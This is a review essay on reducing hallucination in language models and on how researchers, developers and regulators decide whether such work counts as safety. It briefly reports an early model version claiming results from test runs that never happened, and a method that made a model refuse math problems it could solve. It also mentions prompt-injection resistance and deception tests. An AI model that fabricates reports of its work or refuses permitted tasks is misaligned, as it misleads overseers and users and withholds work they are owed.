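*Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, 2026), a review of 116 works, describes three decisions in retrieval: what to search for, which source to trust, and which passages to use. A mistake in any of them can produce the same wrong answer. For example, if someone asks who holds an office and the search returns an old article naming the previous holder, a model that repeats that name is faithful to its source but factually wrong. One system in the review labels each passage with its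 source, which raised accuracy by 2.1 points on one set of questions and lowered it by 0.7 points on another.

Retrieval also doesn't fix overconfidence. *CalibraRL* (2026) found that a model's confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of about 32 percentage points even when it had retrieved passages. The model also abstained on some questions that it could answer correctly nearly every time. If a search finds nothing useful, a benchmark that counts only correct answers still rewards guessing.

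Search does not change the model's parameters, so the model's skill on other tasks stays the same, and the gain disappears when search is unavailable.

### Training that rewards justified abstention

Developers can also penalize errors during training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to the same question, a grader scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. If the grader gives +1 to a correct answer and −1 to anything else, training does not favor "I don't know" over a fabrication. Wei and colleagues compared this two-way reward with a three-way reward of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer.

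The table shows their results for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over four question sets. The abstention figures are what remains after subtracting the correct and wrong answers.

| Training | Search | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 32% | 53% | 15% |
| Two-way reward | No | 37% | 63% | 0% |
| Three-way reward | No | 31% | 21% | 49% |
| None | Yes | 38% | 54% | 8% |
| Two-way reward | Yes | 52% | 48% | 0% |
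| Three-way reward | Yes | 44% | 19% | 37% |

These results fit the grading argument well. The two-way reward produced the most correct answers and almost eliminated abstention. The three-way reward cut wrong answers by more than half compared with the untrained model. It lowered accuracy by about one point without search, but with search it reduced errors and raised accuracy. Its accuracy was still eight points below that of the two-way reward, so it would rank lower if models were judged by accuracy alone.

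The model abstained more often on harder questions. It abstained on 84.5% of the questions that almost no method could answer, compared with 24% of the full set from which the researchers drew them. Wei and colleagues describe this as an improved ability to recognise the limits of the model's knowledge. So the training seems to have changed the model's disposition to abstain and also improved its skill at judging when to do so.

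With this method, accuracy on the GSM8K mathematics problems rose slightly, from 83.0% to 84.6%, although the training questions were factual. R-Tuning, a cruder method, did far worse. Researchers sampled 256 answers to each training question and, if none was correct, trained the model to reply "I don't know". The model then abstained on 91% of the mathematics problems and got only 2% right, even though the original model could solve most of them.

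The size of the reward for abstaining also matters. When Wei and colleagues gave half a point for abstaining, the model abstained more and made fewer errors, but its accuracy on one test fell from 57% to 51%. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for abstaining reduced errors without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models.

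Training can also get stuck, because the usual algorithm scores each answer relative to the others in its group. In a group of only wrong answers and abstentions, abstaining always scores above average. *KARL* (2026) reports that such groups can dominate early training and push a model into an "abstention trap", where it stops trying to answer before it has learned which questions it can get right. Wei and colleagues saw no such collapse with the same three-way reward. The outcome may depend on how often the model is right at the start, because with this reward abstaining scores below average only in groups with more correct answers than wrong ones.

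Training with a fixed reward gives the model one level of caution, which cannot suit every user. He et al. therefore trained a single model to follow whatever confidence target t the user states, penalizing wrong answers by t/(1 − t), as Kalai et al. had proposed for tests.

They also worked out that the earlier attempt had failed because the usual algorithm cancels the larger penalty that a higher target puts on wrong answers. Suppose a group contains one correct answer and three wrong ones. Each wrong answer loses one point at a target of 50% and nine points at 90%. The algorithm subtracts the group's average from each score, then divides by the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the scores are. The correct answer then counts as +1.73 and each wrong answer as −0.58 at either target, so the model has little to learn from.

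He and colleagues left out the division. As a result, the penalty grows without limit as the target approaches 100%, and the largest penalties made training unstable. They solved this by gradually shrinking all the rewards at high targets during training, which leaves the break-even confidence unchanged.

As the user's target rose from 10% to 90%, the resulting 4-billion-parameter model's average abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, still nine points short of the 90% target. On a set of competition mathematics problems, raising the target removed wrong answers much faster than correct ones.

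This training changed general skill very little. When the researchers made the models answer every question, the larger one averaged 52.4% accuracy over eight benchmarks, compared with 52.3% after the usual training, and the smaller one averaged 46.6%, compared with 47.1%. But the average shortfall from the target dropped from 13 points to 8 in the larger model and from 15 to 11 in the smaller one. The small model trained this way was less overconfident than the large one trained in the usual way, although its accuracy was 5.7 points lower.

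The method worked badly on obscure facts. On SimpleQA Verified, both models abstained more after the new training, but they did not learn to pick out the few facts they knew, and the answers they still gave fell almost as far short of the target as before. He and colleagues note that errors on such tests mostly come from missing knowledge, which leaves few questions that the model can usefully separate from the rest.

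### Adjusting activations at run time

The fourth method changes a model's activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer produces as the model processes text. A researcher records the activations for true statements and for false ones, averages each set, and subtracts one average from the other. The result is a direction in the space of activations that may correspond to truth. While the model writes an answer, the researcher adds a multiple of this direction to its activations, which makes some words more likely and others less likely. The parameters stay the same, so the researcher can switch the adjustment off at any time.

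Finding such a direction is easier than showing that it is useful. Huang notes that a researcher may be able to predict from a model's activations whether a statement is true without having shown that changing those activations makes the model's statements truer. The effect also depends on which layer the researcher edits, at which word, and how strongly.

*The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) reports how the strength of the intervention affected ten models with between 3 and 14 billion parameters. It measures an "FC rate", which most likely means the rate of false commitments, where a model answers when it should have abstained. As the strength rose from 1 to 3, this rate fell from 38% to 15% in one version of Qwen, but only from 43% to 41% in one version of Google's Gemma. At a strength of 1,000, the rate returned to about its level at 1 in most of the models, but fell further in the two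 Gemma models. A developer would therefore have to tune the strength separately for each model. The rate of false commitments also doesn't measure how many correct answers the model gave up.

Adjusting a model's activations can help it use a fact it has overlooked or make it more likely to abstain, but cannot supply a fact that it never learned and that is missing from its prompt. The side effects are harder to predict than those of search because the same activations may serve other purposes, so an edit meant to make the model more truthful could also change which harmful requests it refuses. Huang argues that researchers should separately measure factual correctness, faithfulness to a source, informativeness and the share of questions answered, since a method can improve one while worsening another.

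The four methods change different components of a hallucination score:

| Method | Main component changed | Correct answers | Wrong answers | Abstentions | Unrelated skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale and data | Knowledge | Usually more | Fewer or more | Often fewer | Scale improves them; fine-tuning on facts can damage them |
| Search | Knowledge available to the system | More | Usually fewer | Often fewer | Unchanged without search |
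| Rewarding justified abstention | Willingness to abstain, and some skill in knowing when | Similar or slightly fewer; more with search | Far fewer | More | Little change if done well |
| Adjusting activations | Use of existing knowledge, or willingness to abstain | Varies | Fewer at suitable strengths | Often more | Depends on the edit |

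## Tests for deciding what counts as safety

In the invented example, a developer tried three ways to improve one model: making it larger, training it to abstain, and giving it web search. All three reduced the number of false statements. Whether each one counts as safety depends on the test, and people in the field use at least five. Depending on the test, they consider why someone did the work, whether it changed what the model can do or what it tends to do, whether it raised safety more than capability, whether the gain is statistically separate from general capability, or whether the work prevents harm. Few people say which test they are using, so two people can agree on every fact about a model and still disagree about whether a change to it counts as safety.

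### Purpose

The simplest test is to ask why the researchers did the work. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's Safety Conception counts a project as AI safety if it aims to reduce harm. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) also start with purpose in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*. Their "x-risk sheet" has 15 questions that researchers answer about their own work. The first is how they intend the work to reduce existential risk (x-risk), which Hendrycks and Mazeika define as a risk that can permanently curtail humanity's long-term potential.

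A good reason to classify research by its aim is that most research fails, and a failed attempt to cure cancer is still cancer research. If only successful work counted, nobody could call a project safety research until it was over.

But a purpose test can label almost anything as safety. Suppose a company's safety team trains a larger model because it believes that the most careful developer should have the best model. Hendrycks and Mazeika reject this argument. They think it highly dubious that one company could reliably keep a large lead, and say that even if it could, putting more resources into safety research might reduce risk more. They also reject the argument that researchers must advance capabilities to study long-term safety problems. They reply that plenty of neglected problems can already be studied, and that other people will advance capabilities anyway.

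The purpose test also fails in the other direction. An engineer might train a customer service chatbot to stop inventing refund policies because the invented policies cost the company money. The test counts this as commercial work, even if a safety team is using the same method and getting the same result. It classifies work by the motives of the people doing it, which doesn't show whether the model became safer.

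### Ability or disposition

Another view distinguishes safety work, which changes what a model tends to do, from capability work, which changes what it can do. This distinction underlies the contrast between capability and "aimability" that Ren and colleagues dismiss as dubious. Hendrycks and Mazeika base it on the distinction between intellectual and moral virtues, citing Aristotle. They point out that an agent can be knowledgeable, quick-witted and rigorous without being honest, just or kind.

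Researchers can apply this test fairly directly to hallucination by making the model answer every question before and after the change. If it gets the same share right each time, its knowledge has not increased, so added knowledge can't explain any fall in wrong answers when it is free to abstain. By this test, GPT-5-mini and o4-mini have about the same amount of knowledge, although GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors when it could decline to answer.

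Forced answering cannot show whether a model that abstains more has become more cautious or better at recognising its own ignorance. The three-way reward that Wei and colleagues used seems to have produced both changes. Many useful safety properties likewise combine a skill with a disposition. To resist a prompt injection (a malicious instruction hidden in a web page or document), an AI agent needs the skill to notice the instruction and the disposition not to follow it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the company's tests of its new model, reports that resistance to such attacks rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. It would be odd to exclude from safety whatever part of that gain came from better detection.

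A change in disposition doesn't always make anyone safer, either. Training a model to keep working on hard problems for longer makes it better at most things, including breaking into computers. R-Tuning made a model decline school mathematics problems that it could solve, a very large change in disposition that protects nobody. Training on human preferences is harder to classify. Developers often present it as a way to make a model behave as people want, but Ren and colleagues note that people prefer smarter models, so training a model to please them also trains it to be smarter.

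There is also the practical problem that a false statement does not show what caused it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two sets of safeguards, gives an example from an early version. In a chat where it could not run code, the model rewrote a computer game's opponent and reported that one strategy "wins decisively" in test runs that had never happened. A user would take this for an ordinary hallucination, but when Anthropic used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into words, the translation described the passage as a fabricated but plausible summary of an experiment. If the translation is right, the model did not lack knowledge, and giving it more would not have helped.

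### Differential progress

Hendrycks and Mazeika prefer to judge work by its effect on the balance between safety and capability. They argue that greater capability prevents some accidents but makes misuse more dangerous, a point Ren and colleagues later repeated. An improvement that makes a model safer by making it smarter therefore has an uncertain effect on total risk.

Hendrycks and Mazeika use the term "capabilities externality" for a gain in general capability that is a side effect of pursuing a safety score. On a graph with general capability along the bottom and the safety score up the side, research with this side effect moves a model up and to the right, rather than straight up. Without calling capability bad, they argue that safety research should improve safety by more than it would have improved by default, and other people are already improving general capability.

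They apply this to truthfulness, which they divide into accuracy, calibration and honesty. Raising accuracy "clearly advances general capabilities", so they advise researchers who want a clear safety gain to work on calibration and honesty instead. In a rough ranking of research problems, they rate honesty as far more neglected than "interpretable uncertainty", the area that includes calibration.

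Questions 9 to 14 of the x-risk sheet deal with the balance between safety and capability, and two of them call for written answers. Question 9 is how the work improves safety more than it improves general capabilities. For the abstaining model, the developer could answer that training removed 37 wrong answers per 100 questions but only two correct ones. For question 10, researchers have to argue against their own work by naming a way in which it speeds up general capabilities or brings existential risks closer. The developer might admit that businesses will more readily leave an AI agent unattended if it reliably stops when unsure, and that revenue from such agents will help pay for more powerful models.

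The other four questions are checkboxes, and each ticked box is some evidence that the work does not improve the balance. Hendrycks and Mazeika did not consider the three improvements in the example, so the answers below reflect one reading of their questions.

| Question | Larger model | Trained to abstain | With web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11. Does the work advance tasks that capabilities researchers usually study? | Yes | Partly, since the task is still question answering | Yes |
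| 12. Does it serve general goals such as prediction, informativeness, reasoning or "models accessing the Internet"? | Yes | No, the model becomes less informative | Yes, by name |
| 13. In people, does general cognitive ability or education strongly predict the skill? | Yes | Unclear | Probably |
| 14. Does safety improve along with, or because of, other capabilities? | Yes | Mostly no | Yes |

Hendrycks and Mazeika say that no single answer is decisive. They also want researchers to report how much a method improves a safety score and how much it changes scores that correlate with general capability, such as accuracy at classifying photographs. Wei and colleagues did roughly this for abstention. Their three-way reward cut wrong answers by more than half while barely changing the model's score on school mathematics, which makes it one of the clearest examples of differential progress in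 the work on hallucination.

Most cases are harder because safety and capability have no common unit. The larger model gives 15 fewer wrong answers and 20 more correct ones, but we can't tell from these counts whether it gained more safety than capability. Hendrycks and Mazeika refer to a safety-capabilities ratio, but they qualify the term with "so to speak".

The balance can also improve because capability falls. In one worked example, they fill in the sheet for adversarial training, which trains an image classifier on pictures altered to fool it. The method lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures and makes training considerably more expensive. They conclude that it directly improves the balance, but they also tick question 8, on whether the work trades off strongly against general capability or economic utility, because companies under competitive pressure tend not to adopt safeguards with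 such drawbacks. Abstention training has a milder version of this problem, since it can lower a model's rank on leaderboards that count only correct answers.

The test gives the wrong answer, at least in the broad sense of safety, for a product such as a medical chatbot with search. If search reduced wrong answers about drug doses as sharply as it reduced errors in the invented example, it could prevent many injuries, but it would still get a tick on nearly every question in the table. Hendrycks and Mazeika might fairly reply that they designed the sheet for existential risk, and that companies will add search to their products without help from safety researchers.

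### Separability from general capability

Ren and colleagues, including Hendrycks and Mazeika, wanted to replace such arguments with a statistic. They describe the earlier paper as a philosophical discussion with "narrow empirical analysis". That paper's only results of this kind were a small set on anomaly detection, a model's ability to notice unusual inputs. Ordinary image classifiers that were more accurate were also better at detecting anomalies, but some methods improved detection without raising accuracy much.

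Ren and colleagues apply the same idea to many safety benchmarks. They propose defining AI safety, within machine learning research, as a set of research goals that are "empirically separable from generic capabilities advancements". To test for this separation, they use the capabilities correlation, which compares how models rank on a safety benchmark with how they rank on general capability. If the most capable models also do best on the benchmark, developers will make progress on it through their usual capabilities work, and they can present that progress as safety work.

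This test has an advantage over the x-risk sheet because nobody has to guess whether a skill "sounds like" capability. But it classifies benchmarks, while the other tests classify pieces of work. Abstention training improves some scores and not others, so a developer who wants to know whether it counts as safety can learn only whether each score it improves is separable.

A benchmark can also be separable and have nothing to do with safety. A test of how often a model replies in rhyme would probably be separable. Ren and colleagues accept that a low correlation "does not necessarily speak to the quality of the benchmark". The opposite mistake is to dismiss a safety measure because it correlates with capability. Faster cars tend to have better brakes, so speed and braking might be strongly correlated across cars on sale, but brakes are still a safety feature that somebody had to design. If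 the companies with the most capable models also work hardest on abstention, hallucination scores could track capability for a similar reason.

### Harm

In ordinary engineering, safety work is whatever prevents failures that hurt people, and it does not matter whether the product also gets better. This is the test that follows from the broad sense of safety. Although Hendrycks and Mazeika do not use it to sort research, they set out the tools that engineers use to apply it. One is a rough formula:

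Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

The multiplication signs mean only that the three factors interact. Driving more slowly reduces the hazard, choosing less dangerous roads reduces exposure, and wearing a seatbelt reduces vulnerability. Similarly, a model that invents fewer court rulings reduces the hazard, a law firm that keeps chatbots away from its court filings reduces exposure, and one that has a clerk look up every citation reduces vulnerability. All three of these measures count as safety on the harm test, although only the first changes the model.

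Another tool measures reliability in "nines". If a system succeeds with probability p, its number of nines is

k = −log₁₀(1 − p)

so a success rate of 90% is one nine and 99.99% is four. Suppose that any question which does not end in a wrong answer counts as a success. The starting model in the example then has 0.30 nines, the larger model 0.46, the model with web search 0.82 and the abstaining model 0.89. Claude Fable 5.2, with 12 wrong answers per 100 questions on AA-Omniscience, has 0.92. An engineer would not call any of these systems reliable on questions as hard as those.

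Counting an abstention as a success assumes that not answering is harmless. Someone who asks whether two medicines are dangerous together, and is told "I don't know", might phone a pharmacist or might take both. Too many warnings can also cause harm. Hendrycks and Mazeika list alarm fatigue, in which operators learn to ignore warnings, among the indirect causes of accidents, and a chatbot that hedges every answer could well have that effect. Hendrycks and Mazeika also warn against demanding a direct link between each piece of work and a particular failure, because that leaves out causes such as a company's attitude to safety, the cost of safety features and the pressure to release products quickly.

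The harm test goes wrong when someone applies it to one harm at a time. GPT-6 Astra guesses much less than its predecessor, which would make it a safer model if false statements were the only harm. But OpenAI reports that Astra is also its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability. With the right tools, it can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards in response, which a less capable model would not have required.

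Adding up every harm would avoid this mistake, and Hendrycks and Mazeika ask researchers to show a reduction in total risk. But nobody knows how to weigh a few thousand invented citations against a slightly higher chance of a serious cyberattack. Without that total, the harm test excludes very little, so it is little help to a funder who has to reject most applicants.

### The tests applied to the three improvements

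| Test | Larger model | Trained to abstain | With web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Depends on the developer's reasons | Depends on the developer's reasons | Depends on the developer's reasons |
| Ability or disposition | Capability | Mostly safety | Capability of the model and tool together |
| Differential progress | Capability | Safety | Capability |
| Separability | Probably capability | Probably safety | Depends on whether the capability tests also allow search |
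| Harm | Safety, if misuse does not outweigh it | Safety, if missing answers do little harm | Safety, if misuse does not outweigh it |

The larger model counts as a safety improvement only under the harm test, unless its developer had the right motives. So a company that says its larger model is safer because it hallucinates less is relying on the harm test. A critic who calls that claim safetywashing is relying on the differential progress or separability test.

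The results vary most for search. If researchers measure general capability without tools, search raises the system's factual score but not its capability score, so the gain looks separable. If they allow search in both sets of tests, both scores are likely to rise. By contrast, the x-risk sheet lists internet access as a capability goal.

Abstention training has the best claim to being called a safety improvement, but the claim is weaker than the table suggests. It depends on whether the training left the model's knowledge nearly intact and whether the model abstains mostly when it would have been wrong. R-Tuning met neither condition on mathematics problems.

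### How institutions classify hallucination

The leading developers all report on hallucination when they release a model, though in different places. None has a published safety framework that makes a release depend on hallucination.

Anthropic treats hallucination as a matter of alignment. In the September 2026 system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, "Honesty and hallucinations" is part of chapter 6, the alignment assessment, while tests of coding, mathematics and professional work are in chapter 8, "Capabilities". Anthropic did much the same all year. Its April *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview has a section with the same title in the chapter on the model's behaviour. In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 had markedly improved on hallucination, and the same sentence mentioned sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them. For Claude Opus 5, it reported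 "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently stated an answer that it was unsure of. The November card again puts honesty in the alignment chapter, according to the section numbers given in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

Anthropic seems to apply the ability-or-disposition test here, but its main measure of factual hallucination mixes the two. That measure is the net score on the public questions from AA-Omniscience, which rises when a model knows more, even if its tendency to guess stays the same. Anthropic reports the score under alignment, while Artificial Analysis counts accuracy on the same test towards its Intelligence Index. Anthropic also publishes the shares of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions, so readers can separate knowledge from the tendency to guess. Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave more correct and more wrong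 answers. Its net score, 0.57 on a scale from −1 to 1, was slightly lower, but the difference was within the margin of error.

Anthropic released the model anyway, and its policy gave it no reason not to. The Responsible Scaling Policy deals with "the most serious, catastrophic risks", and commits the company to test its models against thresholds for such risks and publish the results. One threshold is whether a model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to make a known chemical or biological weapon. There is no threshold for hallucination, so the placement commits Anthropic to little more than disclosure. Other evidence about alignment can affect the company's judgement of catastrophic risk. In this card, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents in cybersecurity tests.

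OpenAI includes hallucination in its safety results but separates it from alignment. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development*, an early version of OpenAI's public safety page sorted evaluations into four groups: harmful content, jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards), hallucinations, and whether a model puts its developer's instructions above a user's. The GPT-6 Astra system card of September 2026 has a separate chapter on hallucination, between "Health" and "Alignment". The chapter is about a page long, and its one subheading covers performance in cases that users had flagged. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in October for GPT-6.1 Terra, keeps the same order.

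The alignment chapter of the Astra card has a separate section on deceptive interactions with users, including tests of deception in coding and of how the model responds when its search tool is broken. OpenAI therefore seems to sort false statements by cause, putting deception under alignment and ordinary error under hallucination. This is close to the distinction between disposition and ability, although a confident guess could go in either chapter.

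OpenAI lists seven points as the most important things to know about Astra's safety, and none of them is about hallucination. They cover cyberattacks, jailbreaks, alignment, monitoring and the handling of dangerous requests. Some of these have consequences for release. OpenAI says its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, required safeguards for Astra even inside the company. OpenAI also introduced alignment tests that can block internal use of a model, and paused work that did not comply with the new safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) lists the framework's tracked risk categories as biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself, and a bad hallucination score does not trigger any action under these categories.

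Whether medical answers count as safety is just as unsettled. OpenAI reports HealthBench, a test of how well models handle health questions, in a chapter next to hallucination, while Anthropic reports it under capabilities.

Google DeepMind has come closest to treating hallucination as a question of product quality. Its November 2025 model card for Gemini 3 Pro lists hallucination among the general limitations of such models and puts a factual accuracy test in the same table as mathematics and coding tests. Its Frontier Safety Framework sets levels of dangerous capability for areas such as weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and automated AI research but, like the other two companies' frameworks, has none for hallucination.

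The three frameworks use the narrow sense of safety, and the companies' system cards use a broader one. Using both is defensible, since a company could hardly hold back every model that sometimes gets a date wrong. But a hallucination result under the heading "alignment" or in a safety report is much less significant than a reader might assume from its placement.

Public bodies more often use the harm test. Bengio and colleagues use it in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* when they class hallucination as a malfunction, but the report surveys evidence for governments and does not commit them to anything.

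The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses the word "confabulation" rather than "hallucination" for false content that a system states confidently. Its 2024 generative AI profile, a guide to managing the risks of systems that produce text and images, lists confabulation as one of 12 risks, alongside help with chemical and biological weapons. NIST suggests specific actions, such as checking the sources and citations in a system's output before and after release, but following the profile is voluntary.

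The European Union addresses hallucination in two places and uses a different sense of safety in each. Its 2025 code of practice for general-purpose models gives developers a way to show that they are meeting their duties under the EU AI Act. Companies that sign it must always assess four risks for the most powerful models: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Hallucination is not one of the four, but an appendix lists it among the model tendencies that companies should consider when they look for further large-scale risks. The code therefore treats hallucination as a tendency that might contribute to a catastrophe, and sets no limit on how often it may happen.

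The AI Act itself comes closest to setting a condition for release. Article 15 requires "high-risk" systems to be appropriately accurate, and providers must state the level of accuracy in the instructions for use. Once these duties take effect, a provider will have to show that its system meets them before putting it on the European market. The duties cover only certain uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and helping judges research the law. A general chatbot is not high-risk merely because it invents rulings, and a legal research tool that is high-risk when made for judges is not in that category when made for lawyers.

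The Act also gives providers considerable freedom in how they measure accuracy. A provider that reports the share of questions its system answers correctly would improve that figure by using a larger model or web search. Training the system to abstain could slightly lower the figure while removing most of the system's false statements.

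## Whether hallucination scores track general capability

The separability test depends on whether the models that do best on a safety benchmark are also the most capable ones. Ren and colleagues measured this in 2024 for a wide range of safety benchmarks, including several for truthfulness and hallucination. They used 27 base models and 26 chat models (models trained further to act as assistants), all with public weights, from families such as Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 1.5. The sample left out the best models even at the time. OpenAI's GPT-4o, which the researchers scored separately, scored well above every chat model on the list. Their figures therefore describe a group of models that is now outdated.

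### How to calculate a capabilities correlation

The calculation starts with a table with a row for each model and a column for each of 12 capability tests, such as school mathematics, medical exam questions and common-sense reasoning. Ren and colleagues rescaled every column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that a test with widely spread scores would not dominate.

They then reduced the 12 columns to one number per model with principal component analysis. This method finds the set of weights, one for each test, that spreads the models' weighted totals as far apart as possible. If z₁ to z₁₂ are a model's rescaled scores and w₁ to w₁₂ are the weights,

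capability score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

A model that does well on one of these tests usually does well on the rest, so a single score captured 71% of the variance among the chat models and 78% among the base models. The chat models' scores ranged from −7.56 for the smallest version of Qwen 1.5 to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B. The researchers didn't set each test's weight in the score by hand, but they did choose the 12 tests, and a different choice would have given a somewhat different measure of general capability.

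Finally, they ranked the models by capability score and by safety score, turning every safety score round where necessary so that higher meant safer. The capabilities correlation is the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. If no models tie,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Identical rankings give 100%, and opposite rankings give −100%. With five models, if the top two swap places and so do the bottom two, Σd² is 4 and the correlation is 80%.

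The formula uses only ranks, so the correlation doesn't reflect how much the safety score changes. A benchmark on which the worst model scores 50% and the best scores 51% could still have a correlation of 100%. Ren and colleagues therefore also looked at the slope, or how steeply the safety score rises with capability.

For comparison, they note that scores on the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams, correlate at 81.5%. Their capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. They count anything below 40% as low. They do not derive that threshold, although it is close to the smallest correlation that would be statistically significant with 26 models at the usual 5% level.

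### The results for truthfulness and hallucination

The best-known benchmark in the study is *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), a set of 817 questions written to elicit popular misconceptions. In the multiple-choice version, the model picks the true answer from a list, and in the free-form version, it writes a sentence or two. Ren and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge whether each free-form answer was true and whether it was informative. "I have no comment" counts as true but not informative.

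In HaluEval, the model reads an answer, a line of dialogue or a summary and decides whether it contains a hallucination, instead of answering a question itself. The sycophancy test measures how often a model repeats the answer the user seems to prefer.

| Test | Base models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 69.7% | 81.2% |
| TruthfulQA, free-form: true | 74.7% | 32.8% |
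| TruthfulQA, free-form: true and informative | 49.6% | 72.9% |
| HaluEval, questions | 46.5% | 18.4% |
| HaluEval, summaries | 53.5% | 34.2% |
| HaluEval, dialogue | 69.2% | about 89% |
| Avoiding sycophancy | −65.6% | −66.8% |

Among chat models, scores on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA tracked the capability score more closely than did four of the 12 tests that make up that score, including both mathematics tests. They also had a correlation of 83.1% with training compute. Ren and colleagues conclude that in chat models TruthfulQA "seems to be a rebrand for accuracy". They call it a "jangle fallacy" to assume that two things must differ because they have different names.

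A high correlation makes safetywashing possible but does not show that anyone has done it. Ren and colleagues describe three ways it can happen. People may treat research as safety work because a safety team produced it, which need not be deliberate. A company may also present capability work as safety work to look responsible, or a researcher may do so to win a grant.

In an appendix, the researchers extend their conclusion from misconceptions to hallucination, which they say is "generally prone to safetywashing" because it decreases as models improve. All 12 truthfulness and HaluEval correlations in the table are positive, as they claim, and the base models support the conclusion fairly well, with no correlation below 46.5%. But for chat models, which are what people use, three of the six correlations fall below the researchers' own 40% threshold, so "sometimes prone" would be a fairer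 summary. Combining the three parts of HaluEval gives a correlation of 56.7%, which is above the threshold but obscures a gap of about 70 points between questions and dialogue.

The low figures are also imprecise. With 26 models, a standard approximation gives a 95% interval of roughly −22% to 53% for HaluEval's questions and −7% to 63% for free-form truthfulness. The interval for multiple choice is about 62% to 91%. These intervals are probably too narrow, because they treat the models as independent, and eight of the 26 are different sizes of Qwen 1.5. A moderate correlation therefore remains possible for the tests that look separable from general capability.

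Still, the difference between 32.8% and 72.9% makes sense. A chat model can avoid false statements by declining to comment, and how readily it declines depends heavily on how its developer trained it. To give answers that are also informative, the model needs knowledge. The hallucination rate and accuracy on AA-Omniscience differ in the same way. Of the hypothetical developer's three improvements, abstention training would raise the TruthfulQA score for truthfulness alone, but probably not the score that also requires informative answers.

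Among the base models, by contrast, the more capable ones gave more true answers but fewer informative ones, with a correlation of −49.1% between capability and informativeness, so part of their apparent progress may have come from saying less.

HaluEval is weaker evidence about hallucination than its name suggests. It tests whether a model can spot someone else's false statements, and a model that does this well can still make something up when asked a question. The benchmark also doesn't measure whether a model is willing to abstain.

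Sycophancy got worse with capability in both groups. This matters for hallucination because a model that tells users what they want to hear may state a falsehood even when it has the right answer available. Ren and colleagues found a similar contrast in ethics, where scores on a test of moral knowledge had an 82.2% correlation with capability, while scores on a test of power-seeking and harmful behaviour in text adventure games had a −49.9% correlation. They suggest that tests of knowledge may track capability while tests of propensity may not, but they warn against relying on this distinction without measuring the correlation.

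Half of the questions in BBQ, a test of social bias, are an even closer parallel to abstention, because the right response is that the passage does not say. Scores on these questions had a correlation with capability of −37.3% among chat models and 30.8% among base models. In the other half, the passage gives enough information to answer, and the correlation among chat models was 76.8%. Ren and colleagues criticise Google DeepMind for reporting scores on these answerable questions as a safety result, since the designers of BBQ had included them only for comparison.

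### Why the Brier score follows accuracy

The choice of formula matters more for calibration than for any other part of hallucination. The Brier score and the RMS (root mean square) calibration error are both used to measure calibration, but only the Brier score closely tracks accuracy.

In its simplest form, the Brier score is the average squared gap between a model's confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. Take all the questions on which a model has confidence c, and suppose that it gets a share a of them right. Each right answer adds (1 − c)², and each wrong answer adds c². The average is

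a(1 − c)² + (1 − a)c² = a − 2ac + c² = (a − c)² + a(1 − a)

The first term on the right is the squared calibration error, which is zero when confidence matches accuracy. The second, which Ren and colleagues call the refinement term, does not depend on the model's confidence for this group of questions, and it shrinks as *a* approaches 100%. Averaging both terms over all questions gives the full Brier score. The RMS calibration error is the square root of the averaged first term, so it excludes refinement.

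The first three rows of this table show the invented models used earlier to explain calibration, each of which gets 60% of questions right. The fourth row shows a model that gets 90% right and always answers with 100% confidence.

| Confidence | Right | Calibration term | Refinement term | Brier score | RMS calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% on every question | 60% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0 |
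| 90% on half, 30% on half | 60% | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 95% on every question | 60% | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 35 points |
| 100% on every question | 90% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 10 points |

The fourth model has the best Brier score because it answers more questions correctly, even though it is overconfident and two of the others are perfectly calibrated. When models differ a lot in accuracy, the refinement term can easily outweigh the calibration term.

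Among chat models tested on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of academic subjects, Ren and colleagues found a correlation with accuracy of 95.5% for Brier score and 20.1% for RMS calibration error, after reversing both measures so that higher is better. The correlations for image classifiers were similar, at 98.5% and 15.2%. These figures are not directly comparable with those for TruthfulQA, which are correlations with the capability score rather than with accuracy on the test itself.

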